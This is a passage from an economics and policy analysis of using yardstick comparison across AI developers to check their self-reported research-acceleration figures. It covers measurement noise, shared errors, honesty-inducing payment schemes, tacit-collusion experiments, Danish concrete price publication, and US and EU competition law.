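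Noise in the reports weakens the comparison further. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, implies a typical error of about 0.3 if the errors are roughly symmetrical. If every report has errors of that size, the typical gap between an honest report and the prediction grows from 0.25 to 0.41, even if ρ is 0.8, and the chance of catching the understatement falls from 52% to 23%.

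The best prediction is not always the average of the peers. It lies between that average and *m*, and the peers' average gets a weight of

(*n* − 1)ρ / (1 + (*n* − 2)ρ)

With four peers, the weight is 0.94 when ρ is 0.8, so the discriminatory yardstick is almost right. When ρ is 0.3, the weight is only 0.63, and the regulator will make poor predictions if it gets *m* wrong, which it could easily do. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If the regulator assumed an average of 1.2 and the real average was 2.0, its prediction would be about 0.05 too low when ρ is 0.8 and 0.3 too low when ρ is 0.3.

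All these calculations require the regulator to know *m*, σ and ρ, but it can barely estimate them from five firms. A single round of reports contains no information about ρ, because a common shock moves all five figures equally and doesn't change the gaps between them. The typical spread within a round is about 0.22 whether σ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.8 or σ is 0.27 and ρ is 0.3.

Even the spread of the reports is hard to estimate. If five reports had a standard deviation of 0.22, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying standard deviation would run from 0.13 to 0.64. More rounds of reports would help, but only if the developers kept working in roughly the same way.

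The formula also gives every pair of developers the same correlation. In practice, two labs that rent the same chips from the same cloud company probably share more shocks with each other than with Google, which designs many of its own chips.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Now suppose every developer understates its figure by 0.3. The average of any developer's peers also falls by 0.3, so the gap between them doesn't change:

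(report − 0.3) − (peers' average − 0.3) = report − peers' average

The ranking and the spread also stay the same. Only the overall level falls, as it could in a bad year for the whole industry. A regulator comparing developers can therefore identify an outlier but can't determine the true level.

Shared errors can make comparing reports less accurate than ignoring them. Suppose common shocks typically move the true figures by 0.2, and firm-specific differences move them by 0.22. All five developers use the same flawed survey, which typically shifts every report by 0.4, in a direction the regulator doesn't know. The reports then have a σ of 0.5 and a ρ of 0.8, as in the first column of the table, so the regulator thinks it can predict a developer's true figure to within about 0.25. Its typical error is actually 0.45. If it had ignored the reports and assumed that every developer was average,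 its typical error would have been 0.30.

Staff surveys could easily produce an error like this. METR (2026) notes that well-calibrated answers are hard to get, and researchers at different labs probably misjudge the effect of AI in similar ways.

Benchmarks may have a much larger shared error. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that benchmark scores imply models can handle with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the length implied by benchmarks was 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. If models at both companies could really handle one-hour tasks (an invented figure), benchmarks would imply 33 hours at OpenAI and 41 at Google. A regulator that compared only those two numbers would see that they differ by about a quarter, but not that both are more than 30 times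 the real length.

Some of that error may arise because benchmark tasks are tidier than office work. A constant error of this kind would cancel out of the growth rate, so it would not affect estimates of acceleration. But Naam finds that the gap is widening. Between June and October, the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend implied, so benchmarks may exaggerate the speed of progress as well as its level.

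Shared errors make audits more valuable. If an audit finds that a survey method used by all five developers led one of them to understate its acceleration by 0.3, the regulator has grounds to correct the other four reports too.

### Using rivals' reports to reward honesty

In theory, a regulator can use the correlation between firms to make honesty each firm's best choice. Armstrong and Sappington explain the method, which they base on work by Joel Demski and David Sappington (1984) and by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean (1985).

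In their example, two firms each have high or low costs, and each is more likely to have low costs if the other does. The regulator lets a firm that reports high costs charge a high price. It also pays that firm a generous sum if the other firm reports high costs, and penalises it if the other reports low costs. A firm that really has high costs expects to break even. A firm with low costs expects to lose money by lying, because it knows the other firm probably has low costs too.

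The same method could apply to research acceleration. Suppose two developers are each either fast or slow, with equal probability, and are the same 80% of the time. A fast developer that passes itself off as slow avoids duties worth $10 million. A developer that claims to be slow receives a reward *R* if its rival also reports being slow, and pays a penalty *P* if its rival reports being fast. The regulator chooses *R* and *P* to meet two conditions:

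- A developer that really is slow breaks even on average: 0.8*R* − 0.2*P* = 0.
- A fast developer that claims to be slow expects to lose the $10 million it would save: 0.2*R* − 0.8*P* = −10.

The solution is a penalty of $13.3 million and a reward of $3.3 million. If the regulator raises both slightly, lying loses money. In general, if the developers are the same for a fraction *a* of the time and lying saves *G*, the penalty is *Ga*/(2*a* − 1) and the reward is *G*(1 − *a*)/(2*a* − 1).

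| How often the developers are the same | Correlation | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | $13.3 million | $3.3 million |
| 55% | 0.1 | $55 million | $45 million |
| 51% | 0.02 | $255 million | $245 million |

In theory, the scheme works however weak the correlation is, but the payments it requires become very large as the correlation weakens. If the law capped the penalty at $20 million, the scheme would work only if the developers were both fast or both slow at least two-thirds of the time. At 55%, a fast developer would save $10 million by lying and expect to lose only $3.6 million under the scheme.

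Risk is also a problem. At 55%, a slow developer that tells the truth breaks even on average but has a 45% chance of paying $55 million, so a company that dislikes risk would want compensation. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* cites research showing that if firms dislike risk or the law limits the payments, such schemes lose their value as the correlation approaches zero.

Faure-Grimaud and Reiche think these objections matter less for large regulated companies, which can afford big penalties and whose shareholders spread their money across many firms. They cite California's attempt to make electricity companies pay $9 billion, and they name Enron as a company nobody suspected of being risk-averse. Enron is an awkward example for a scheme meant to produce honest reports, because it falsified its accounts.

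The largest AI developers could probably afford the penalties too, but it would be harder to persuade a court that an honest developer should pay $55 million because of what its rival reported.

The regulator also has to know the correlation. If it sets the payments assuming that developers are the same 80% of the time, but they are the same only 70% of the time, an honest slow developer loses $1.7 million on average and a fast one that lies gains $1.7 million. In Faure-Grimaud and Reiche's model, the regulator needs to run this test only once, because each firm's costs never change. A regulator of AI developers would have to repeat it, since a slow developer can become fast within months.

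Even when the scheme works, it makes reports honest but not necessarily accurate. If two fast developers believe they are slow because of a flawed survey, both will say so in good faith and collect the reward. They could also collect it if both lied, because the scheme gives a developer a reason to be honest only if it expects its rival to be honest.

### Which shocks do developers share?

The events of 2025 and 2026 show some of what raises and lowers ρ, though they don't provide a value for it. Chips are the clearest source of common shocks. Developers depend on a few chipmakers and factories, so a shortage or a better generation of chips affects them all, though not equally.

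Coding models are another shared shock. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Any lab can buy tools like these. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's researchers were using coding agents throughout the day, writing code faster and running more experiments. But developers also use unreleased models that their rivals can't buy, so part of this gain is specific to each firm.

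Developers also use the same benchmarks, but a change in a benchmark affects what they report without affecting how fast they are. If every developer used benchmarks on which the best models were already close to full marks, progress would seem to slow everywhere at about the same time. In the model, this is a shared bias, but a regulator could easily mistake it for a common shock.

OpenAI's pauses were firm-specific. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that OpenAI was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The two pauses totaled about 25 days. If all research had stopped then, a developer that normally ran at 3.0 would have averaged 2.8 over the year and 2.2 over the third quarter. The real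 effect was smaller because much of the work continued. Still, short interruptions would look more important in more frequent reports.

The US government caused a firm-specific shock at Anthropic in 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, and they returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

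Losing customers for 19 days could have slowed Anthropic's research by reducing revenue, or sped it up by freeing chips for experiments. Any customers who switched to a rival would have used more of that rival's chips. A shock like this can push two developers' figures in opposite directions, which would lower the correlation between them.

The same shock can also reach developers at different times. The speed-up that came with reasoning models in 2024 seems to be an example. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, when the industry's best score on its capabilities index began to grow about 90% faster. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments begun in 2024, argues that this was mostly OpenAI speeding up and taking the lead. Anthropic's trend showed no such change until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled.

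nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's recent speed-up is simply the 2024 one arriving late, as the company scaled up the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. If so, AI coding tools would explain much less of it than METR thinks. The timing is a reasonable argument for this, because nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to coding agents, which were then much weaker. On the other hand, Anthropic was already selling a reasoning model in February 2025, months before its trend changed. METR also saw private evidence on the causes that nostalgebraist did not.

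A delay like this would be a problem for a regulator that compared figures from the same date. In the year between the two changes, it would have seen one developer running at twice its old pace and the other at its usual pace, and it might have suspected one of misreporting, though both went through the same change.

The industry's best score can also start rising faster when no developer has sped up. Suppose the leading developer improves by 10 points a year and a second developer improves by 20. When the second overtakes the first, the best score starts rising by 20 points a year instead of 10. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the growth rate of their combined revenue rises as Anthropic's share of it increases. A regulator that wants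 to identify common shocks should therefore look at each developer's trend separately.

### Is Anthropic's figure 1.9 or 1.4?

In METR's assessment of Anthropic, data from peers lowered the estimated pace from 1.9 times the baseline, using Anthropic's models alone, to 1.4 times, using models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the overall acceleration. If the same share applies to the smaller speed-up, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.3 times the baseline, much further from the doubling that Anthropic treats as a warning sign.

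According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case the data from other developers correct a mistake and 1.9 is probably too high. Brinsa mentions the related possibility that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 makes the later rise look steeper.

A small error in one score could account for much of the apparent speed-up. At roughly 15 points a year, Anthropic's index would have risen by about 24 points between March 2024 and October 2025, and then by 29 in the following year. If the October 2025 score was 4 points too low, which is about three months of progress at the earlier rate, the real gains were 28 and 25 points, and the speed-up was 1.4 rather than about 1.9. This calculation uses only the start and end of each period, whereas METR fitted trends to many models.

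METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The rivals' scores would then be a poor standard for Anthropic, and 1.9 might be closer to the truth. In the model, this is a bias that differs between developers. The two explanations support opposite conclusions, so a regulator can't settle the matter by taking the midpoint.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which examined the jump in scores at Mythos Preview, suggested the opposite about Anthropic's tuning. Anthropic might optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, it said, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent tests. It also suggested that Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for that model, in which case the jump could be temporary. METR has since ruled out faster growth in training compute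 as the cause of the overall acceleration, but a regulator would still need independent tests to check the tuning.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the drop to 1.4 among the assessment's important limitations but still considers the main finding significant. That seems right, because both figures show faster progress. But the difference would matter a great deal to a regulator deciding whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of 2.

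More evidence from inside the company might show which explanation is correct. But Anthropic said it redacted much of what METR saw to remove information that could speed up other developers. Developers may therefore be most reluctant to let rivals see the data that would make a comparison reliable.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, has since provided another possible comparator. It includes a section on an "OpenAI ECI" and data on code, experiments and how researchers spend their time. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that these data should reduce confidence in METR's conclusions about Anthropic. Researchers' use of coding tools had grown by about 900% since July, and a naive reading of the increase in code they changed would suggest an eightfold gain in productivity. Yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. If AI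 were really doubling the pace at Anthropic, Grendel1209 would expect a clear speed-up at OpenAI too, unless the two companies were following very different strategies.

This argument works only if the correlation between the two developers is high. Grendel1209 bases it partly on OpenAI's best model being not far behind Anthropic's, but two developers can have equally good models while improving at different rates. nostalgebraist thinks this happened, with Anthropic catching up because it was improving faster.

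The number of experiments is also an imperfect measure of progress. A shortage of chips or a switch to fewer, larger experiments could hold it down. OpenAI's pauses in August and September may also have reduced it. Weekly counts could help separate these explanations, because a pause should appear as a dip followed by a recovery, while a lasting shortage of chips would keep the number flat.

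## Could the comparison lead developers to align their reports without an agreement?

Shleifer warned that an important limitation of his scheme was its "susceptibility to collusive manipulation" (quoted in Potters and colleagues). If every AI developer reports a modest research acceleration, no report looks too low, just as no water company looks wasteful next to the others if they all let their costs rise.

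Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, give examples of markets where firms can earn collusive profits without communicating, and of others where they would have to communicate. Much depends on what a firm gains by departing from what the others do.

### The arithmetic of breaking ranks

In the two-firm cost model, each firm earns 144 when both compete under the discriminatory yardstick. If both let their costs rise to 20, their price caps also rise to 20, and each earns 400, all of it from slack.

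In a single round, each firm would be tempted to cheat. If one firm cuts its cost to 8 while the other stays at 20, the first can still charge 20 and earns 544. The other can charge only 8 for something that costs it 20, and its payoff falls to 40.

Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose each firm keeps its costs high for as long as the other does, and competes for ever after the first betrayal. Cheating then gains a firm 544 − 400 = 144 once, and costs it 400 − 144 = 256 in every later round. If the firm discounts the future at a rate *r* per round, the later losses are worth 256/*r* today. It stays loyal if that is at least 144, which means that *r* can be no higher than 256/144, or 1.78. In general, collusion can last if

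*r* ≤ (collusive payoff − competitive payoff) / (defector's payoff − collusive payoff)

Under the uniform yardstick, a firm that cuts its cost also lowers its own price, so it gains less from cheating. But firms also lose less from competition, so the punishment for cheating is milder.

| Yardstick | Both compete | Both keep costs high | One firm cheats | Highest discount rate at which collusion can last |
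|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory | 144 | 400 | 544 | 178% per round |
| Uniform | 353 | 400 | 441 | 114% per round |

The discriminatory yardstick has the higher limit, so it allows collusion to last among less patient firms. But if a round is a year, hardly any company discounts the future at a rate close to 114%, so collusion could last under either rule. Competition could also last, because neither firm gains by keeping its costs high alone. The theory does not determine which will happen.

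### What students did in the laboratory

Potters and colleagues recruited students at Tilburg University, most of them studying business or economics, and gave each one a firm to run. They put 16 pairs under the discriminatory yardstick and 13 under the uniform one. In each of 50 rounds, both students in a pair chose a cost between 0 and 25, learned their price caps and set their prices. Students' earnings depended on their payoffs and averaged about $23.

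The students knew when the game would end, which in theory rules out collusion. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both players should cheat then. Since both expect cheating in the last round whatever they do, they have no reason to collude in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The players colluded anyway. Average costs began at about 13 under both rules. Under the discriminatory yardstick, they rose to 18.4 by round 40, whereas competition would have produced 4. Under the uniform yardstick, they peaked at 16.8, not far above the competitive level of 13.1. Costs fell near the end, as one would expect if the players understood that their cooperation depended on future rounds.

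| | Discriminatory | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of rounds with full collusion, out of 50 | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| Pairs that never fully colluded | 19% | over 60% |
| Welfare predicted under competition, as a share of the best possible | 100% | 91% |
| Welfare achieved | 76% | 88% |

The theoretically better rule therefore performed worse in practice, leaving welfare only slightly above the 73% that full collusion would produce.

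Potters and colleagues suggest that signals were clearer under the discriminatory yardstick. A firm that raises its cost there raises only its partner's price cap, so the partner can read the move as an offer to cooperate. Under the uniform yardstick, the same move also raises the firm's own cap, so it might be self-interested. The data fit this explanation. A player whose cost had been lower than the partner's raised it in the next round by an average of 2.7 under the discriminatory yardstick and 1.3 under the uniform one.

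A later experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues at the University of Groningen gives a reason not to generalise too quickly. It compared the two yardsticks with 423 students in groups of two or three, some with firms of equal size and some not. The players could chat before each round and did not know exactly when the game would end. Groups colluded fully in 52.8% of rounds under both rules. In the remaining rounds, prices averaged 7.3 under the discriminatory yardstick and 8.6 under the other, so the discriminatory yardstick performed slightly better overall.

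With two equal firms, the case that Potters and colleagues studied, full collusion was again more common under the discriminatory yardstick, at 74% against 56%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The chat may explain why the yardsticks differed less overall, because players who can write to each other need clear signals less. AI developers that only read one another's reports would be closer to the students in Tilburg, who could not chat.

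Dijkstra and colleagues also tested a best-practice yardstick, which sets everyone's price at the lowest cost in the group. It produced the highest prices of the four designs they compared. The firm with the lowest cost has no reason to cut costs further, because its price would fall by the same amount.

### Are five firms too many to collude?

Merger authorities usually worry that firms coordinate more easily when there are fewer of them. In *Tacit Collusion*, Engel (2015) criticizes them for neglecting more than 50 years of experiments on what affects coordination. Under a uniform yardstick, adding firms may even help them collude. In a working paper, Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2014) found that the number of equal firms had no effect on collusion in theory, but the players in their experiment colluded more, if anything, in larger groups. In the published version, *Industry structure and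 collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017), the theory also allowed for more collusion in larger groups, and the experiment suggested that the effect was stronger than the theory predicted.

The formulas from the Tilburg experiment show how this can happen. With five firms under the uniform yardstick, a firm's own cost has little influence on its price, so competition is fiercer than with fewer firms and each firm earns 256 instead of 353. A firm that broke from collusion would earn about 500. The highest discount rate at which collusion can last rises from 114% to 144%. Under the discriminatory yardstick, that rate stays at 178% regardless of the number of firms.

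In the Groningen results, the effect of adding a firm depended on the yardstick. Moving from two equal firms to three raised the rate of full collusion from 56% to 72% under the uniform yardstick but lowered it from 74% to 63% under the discriminatory one. Research on ordinary markets suggests why the number of firms might have no fixed effect. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* varied the number of firms while holding the incentives to collude constant, and found no direct effect on output or profit.

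Differences between firms seem to matter more than the number of firms. Under the uniform yardstick, three equal firms colluded fully in 72% of rounds, while three firms with a half, a third and a sixth of the market did so in 34%. A regulator of AI developers therefore has some reason to expect less collusion if the developers are unequal, but little reason to expect less just because there are five of them instead of two.

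### When Denmark published the price of concrete

Denmark's competition authority unintentionally ran something close to an experiment on companies, which have more at stake than students do. Makers of ready-mixed concrete posted list prices but gave customers confidential discounts that averaged 25% to 31% of the list price. In October 1993 the authority decided to collect invoices from 18 plants in three regions and publish what each plant actually charged for two grades of concrete. It hoped that builders would shop around and push prices down.

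*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that the average price rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%.

The change was sharpest around Aarhus, Denmark. The authority published its first figures on April 8 and its second set on July 5. Between April and July, prices at the four plants serving the city rose by 20–25%, then levelled off. The largest discounts disappeared, and prices that had varied by up to 30% around the average ended up within 2–4% of it.

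Albaek and colleagues think that publication made it harder to compete in secret. A firm could no longer win a customer with a quiet discount and hope that its rivals wouldn't notice, because it had to expect them to see the discount and respond. The industry could not easily have built such a system itself, because a firm that wants to give secret discounts also wants to lie about them to its trade association. The authority collected real invoices, which gave the firms reliable information about one another.

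A common shock, such as a building boom or higher material costs, seems an unlikely alternative explanation. Construction was recovering, and concrete output rose by almost 20% in 1994, but it stayed below its 1991 level. In 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994, the industry had used only about 41% of its production capacity and 62% of its delivery capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement, the main ingredient, became cheaper.

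The evidence has gaps. Albaek and colleagues had no prices from regions without publication, and the authority refused to share its data from before 1994. The Aarhus region accounts for about 70% of the national index, and prices rose much less in the other two regions. They attribute this to the sample covering only half of the plants around Copenhagen, and to the firms in Northern Jutland being too far apart to compete much. That is plausible, but it leaves one city as the source of the strongest evidence. Still, a recovery in construction would not obviously make neighbouring firms charge the same price, and the timing is hard to dismiss. The authority stopped publishing in 1996, after concluding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only by rising.

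*Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) points out that better information makes collusion easier but also helps firms plan and buyers choose. Buyers of concrete could at least have used the published figures to bargain. Acceleration figures have no equivalent buyers, though outside researchers could check them for errors. Their most attentive readers would probably be the other developers, who could see at once whether a rival had stopped reporting modest numbers.

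### When every firm has the same thing to hide

Comparison is most informative to a regulator when developers' true figures move together, but that is also when developers have the most reason to align their reports. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Pouyet, 2002) studies a regulator with two firms. When the firms' private information is positively correlated, what benefits one firm also benefits the pair, and the regulator has to accept a less efficient outcome to guard against collusion. When the correlation is negative, their interests conflict, and the regulator can sometimes use this to remove the gains from collusion without any loss.

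AI developers' circumstances are probably positively correlated overall. But when a team of researchers leaves one lab for another, the same account of the year would not suit both labs.

Thomas Tangerås examined firms that can sign a secret contract with each other before they learn their own costs. The working paper, *Collusion-Proof Yardstick Competition* (1999), finds that collusion still reduces social welfare when the firms' information is almost perfectly correlated. This contradicted earlier work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, in which the welfare loss disappeared. The published version, *Collusion-proof yardstick competition* (2002), finds that the benefit of the yardstick vanishes as the correlation approaches perfection. Collusion does the most harm in this case because a regulator could otherwise learn almost everything about one firm from the other.

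The published version also says that collusion is costly only if the firms can commit to side payments. This is more reassuring, because a developer could hardly pay a rival openly for a low report. But developers have other dealings with each other. Google, for example, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Such a deal could in theory hide a side payment, though nothing suggests that this one does.

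Tacit coordination has to work without contracts, as it does in Chong and Huet (2006), *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*. There, two firms face the same conditions, good or bad, and report them to a regulator. When conditions are good, both firms would like to report bad ones, because the regulator would then expect less of them. If one firm reports good conditions and the other reports bad ones, the regulator knows that the second is lying.

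Fining a lone liar makes honesty a stable outcome, but joint lying remains stable too. When all the firms lie, none of them faces a fine, so a firm that switches to telling the truth only gives up the profit from the lie. Chong and Huet find that with fines alone, the firms can always sustain collusion, however impatient they are.

A regulator can tempt a firm to stop lying by rewarding it for telling the truth when the other firm lies, but the reward has to exceed what the firm would earn by lying forever. Suppose conditions are good every year, the lie is worth *g* a year to each firm, and each firm values next year's money at a fraction *δ* of this year's. Lying forever is then worth *g*/(1 − *δ*). If *g* is $3 million and *δ* is 0.9 (both invented), the regulator would have to offer more than $30 million for one truthful report.

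Chong and Huet note that a government may not be able to credibly promise such a large reward. The reward also has an upper limit, because a firm in bad conditions might otherwise falsely claim good conditions to collect it.

### A reporting game with two stable outcomes

A similar problem can arise with reports of research acceleration. In a hypothetical game, two developers each have a true figure of 2, and each can report either 2 or 1.5. Reporting 2 brings extra duties that cost $3 million. Reporting 1.5 costs nothing if the rival also reports 1.5, but if the rival reports 2, the gap triggers an audit, at an expected cost of $8 million to the developer that reported 1.5.

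| Cost to the developer | Rival reports 2 | Rival reports 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports 2 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Developer reports 1.5 | $8 million | $0 |

Honest reporting by both developers is stable, because a developer that lowered its report alone would raise its cost from $3 million to $8 million. Understatement by both is also stable, because a developer that switched to an honest report would raise its cost from nothing to $3 million. The developers prefer the outcome in which both understate, since neither then bears any cost.

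In the cost model, colluding firms need the threat of future punishment to stop them cheating. Developers don't need that threat here, because one that reports a different number from its rival loses money immediately. The game doesn't have to last for years, and nobody has to plan a response to a deviation. A developer only needs enough confidence that its rival will also report 1.5.

If a developer thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will understate, a low report has an expected cost of $8(1 − *q*) million. An honest report costs $3 million whatever the rival does, so understating has the lower expected cost only when *q* is above 62.5%. Honesty is also safer because its cost is fixed, so two developers that know little about each other might well both report 2. But one year of low reports, for whatever reason, could make each of them confident enough to understate the next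 year.

With five developers, the result depends on what triggers an audit. Suppose the regulator audits any developer that reports less than at least one of its peers. A developer that understates then avoids an audit only if all four rivals also understate. If the rivals' choices are independent, the developer would have to think each one at least 89% likely to understate before doing so itself.

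Now suppose the regulator audits only developers that report more than 0.25 below the average of their peers. If three of the five understate, each of them has two peers reporting 2 and two reporting 1.5. Their average is 1.75, so none of the three is audited. The other two would then save money by understating too. A developer would understate if it thought each rival was just 46% likely to do so. An average is less sensitive to one peer's measurement error than the highest report is, but it also makes it easier for a developer with a low report to avoid an audit.

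Coordination does not always make reports less honest. In an earlier example, a regulator gave more scrutiny to developers that reported more than their peers, and all five understated by 0.5. None of them gained, because their reports all fell by the same amount, yet each faced an expected penalty of $2.5 million. They would have done better by coordinating on truthful reports. Developers have a reason to understate together only if the regulator also responds to the absolute level of the reports, as it would with a fixed threshold.

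### Could AI developers keep it up?

A threshold of 2 would make coordination easier. Developers that can't talk to each other need some obvious number to settle on, and "just under 2" would be obvious to all of them. Only Anthropic uses this threshold now, but a regulator might apply it to every developer.

There are also few enough developers for each to follow all the others, and they would report repeatedly. A developer unsure what its rivals would do could wait for one round of reports and find out.

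Uncertainty in the measurements would make aligned reports easier to defend. With a range as wide as METR's for Anthropic, a developer whose best estimate was 2 could defend a report of 1.5 without inventing anything, just by choosing the benchmark, baseline or survey question that produced a lower number. But the same uncertainty makes an arrangement harder to enforce. If a rival's figure rises from 1.5 to 2.2, the others can't tell whether it has abandoned the arrangement or its research has really sped up.

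Chong and Huet admit that real firms may have to coordinate how they keep their accounts, which their model leaves out. Developers have many more choices than whether to report 2 or 1.5. A regulator that asked for one headline number would make it easier for them to align their reports.

Rivalry is probably the strongest deterrent to aligning reports. In the two-developer game, an honest report costs the developer $3 million but exposes an understating rival to an $8 million loss. Reporting honestly is therefore worthwhile for a developer that values each dollar its rival loses at more than 37.5 cents. With five developers and the stricter audit rule, one honest report would expose all four rivals to losses totaling $32 million, so the threshold would fall to about 9 cents. Under the averaging rule, one honest report would expose nobody, because each low reporter would be only 0.125 below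 the average of its peers.

Once a developer can gain by breaking from the group, only the prospect of future rounds can keep the group aligned, and that prospect is poor in AI. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that new laws, a merger or a technical breakthrough will end the arrangement. A *δ* of 0.9 then falls to 0.63, and the reward needed to tempt a developer to break from the group in Chong and Huet's model falls from $30 million to about $8 million.

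Staff move between developers, and a researcher who has worked at two labs can tell whether both labs' reports understate acceleration and may say so to a journalist or an official. Concrete companies had less to fear from such disclosures because their higher prices were not secret. But people who change jobs also bring methods and habits, so labs might unintentionally come to measure acceleration in the same flattering way.

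Developers that want to report little acceleration to regulators also have a reason to report more to investors. After telling prospective shareholders that it might soon reach its threshold, Anthropic could not easily have told officials that it was nowhere near. Investors are a weaker check on understatement when a company isn't selling shares or its reports to officials are confidential. Differences in political aims, such as whether a company wants a slowdown, would also make reports diverge.

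Developers would find it harder to settle on a common number if their progress were uneven. A developer whose true figure is 1.4 is below a threshold of 2 and would lose nothing by reporting honestly. One whose true figure is 4 would have to understate by far more than the others, and its products might make a report of 1.9 unbelievable. The Groningen experiments also suggest that unequal firms collude less. The risk of aligned reports would be greatest if the leading developers all reached the threshold at about the same time.

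The developers seem unlikely to hold their figures at a chosen number for years. They could more easily drift towards lenient methods, since each could justify its choice by pointing to what the others did, and none would have to report a number it knew to be false.

### Why a common shock can look like coordination

A regulator that sees five reports rise from about 1.5 to about 1.9 can't tell the cause from the rise alone. New chips may have sped up every lab, or the true figures may have passed 2 while each developer reported just under 2.

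The spread of the reports is better evidence of coordination than their direction. A common shock leaves the gaps between reports unchanged, whereas coordination tends to close them, as it seems to have done in Aarhus. In the earlier examples, developers' true figures typically differ from the common level by 0.22, and each report has an independent error of 0.3. With those values, five honest reports would fall within 0.2 of each other less than 1% of the time. If all five reports fell between 1.8 and 2, the regulator would have good reason to look more closely.

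Closely bunched reports would still not prove that the developers had coordinated. If all five hired the same evaluator or used the same benchmarks, their errors would no longer be independent, and their reports would bunch together even if every developer reported honestly. A regulator needs a standard method to compare the figures, but standardising the method makes bunching weaker evidence of coordination.

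Developers may also learn from one another. Suppose a developer estimates 2.1 but knows the estimate is rough, and its rivals have all reported about 1.5. If it gives their reports the same weight as its own evidence, it will report 1.8. The next developer will see another modest figure and may adjust its own estimate further. The reports then converge on whatever the first few developers reported, even though nobody has lied.

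Financial ties can have a similar effect. Delbono and Lambertini (2019) show that firms can produce outcomes that look exactly like repeated-game collusion when their managers' pay rises with rivals' profits, or when firms own shares in their rivals. A developer that owns part of a rival would lose money if an audit damaged that rival, so it might avoid reporting a figure that made the rival look dishonest, even if the two had never discussed it.

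## What does competition law let developers share and agree on?

Developers probably don't break competition law in the United States or the European Union if each reads the others' reports and they gradually converge on the same modest figure. They take a legal risk if they discuss their figures with one another, and a bigger one if they agree to slow their research.

### Agreements, exchanges and parallel conduct

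| What rivals do | US law (Section 1 of the Sherman Act) | EU law (Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on competition) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree to limit competition, for example on price or output | Often illegal whatever the reasons | Usually illegal, unless the firms prove that consumers share in benefits they could not get with a milder restriction |
| Exchange sensitive information | Illegal if it does competition more harm than good; can also be evidence of an agreement | Can be illegal in itself if it reveals confidential plans; otherwise illegal if it harms competition |
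| Behave alike without contact | Legal | Legal |

An agreement doesn't have to be a contract. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent several film distributors the same letter, naming all of them as recipients, and asked them to impose restrictions on its competitors. The distributors imposed them. The US Supreme Court held that a court could infer an agreement because each distributor knew that the plan depended on the others taking part.

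Similar behaviour alone is not enough to support a claim that competitors made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a claim that telephone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories, because each company could have made that choice separately. Plaintiffs have to allege something more, such as suspicious contacts or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

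US courts usually judge an exchange of information under the "rule of reason", which weighs how much it harms competition against how much it helps competition. An exchange is riskier when there are few firms and the information is recent, secret and specific to each firm. Private sharing of acceleration figures among developers would meet all of these conditions.

EU law is stricter about exchanges of information because it also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. If a company receives a rival's confidential plans and stays in the market, the courts presume that it uses them. In a 2009 case about five Dutch mobile phone operators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting could be enough for a concerted practice.

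The European Commission's horizontal guidelines, in force since July 2023, explain how it applies these rules to cooperation between competitors. Under the guidelines, rivals can break the law just by exchanging information such as pricing intentions, production capacity and future product features. In 2024 the court confirmed, in a case about Portuguese banks, that exchanging information can be illegal even if the firms never agreed on anything else.

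American companies have less official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The agencies said the guidelines no longer reflected court decisions and relied on outdated methods, according to Mondaq's *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance*. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented.

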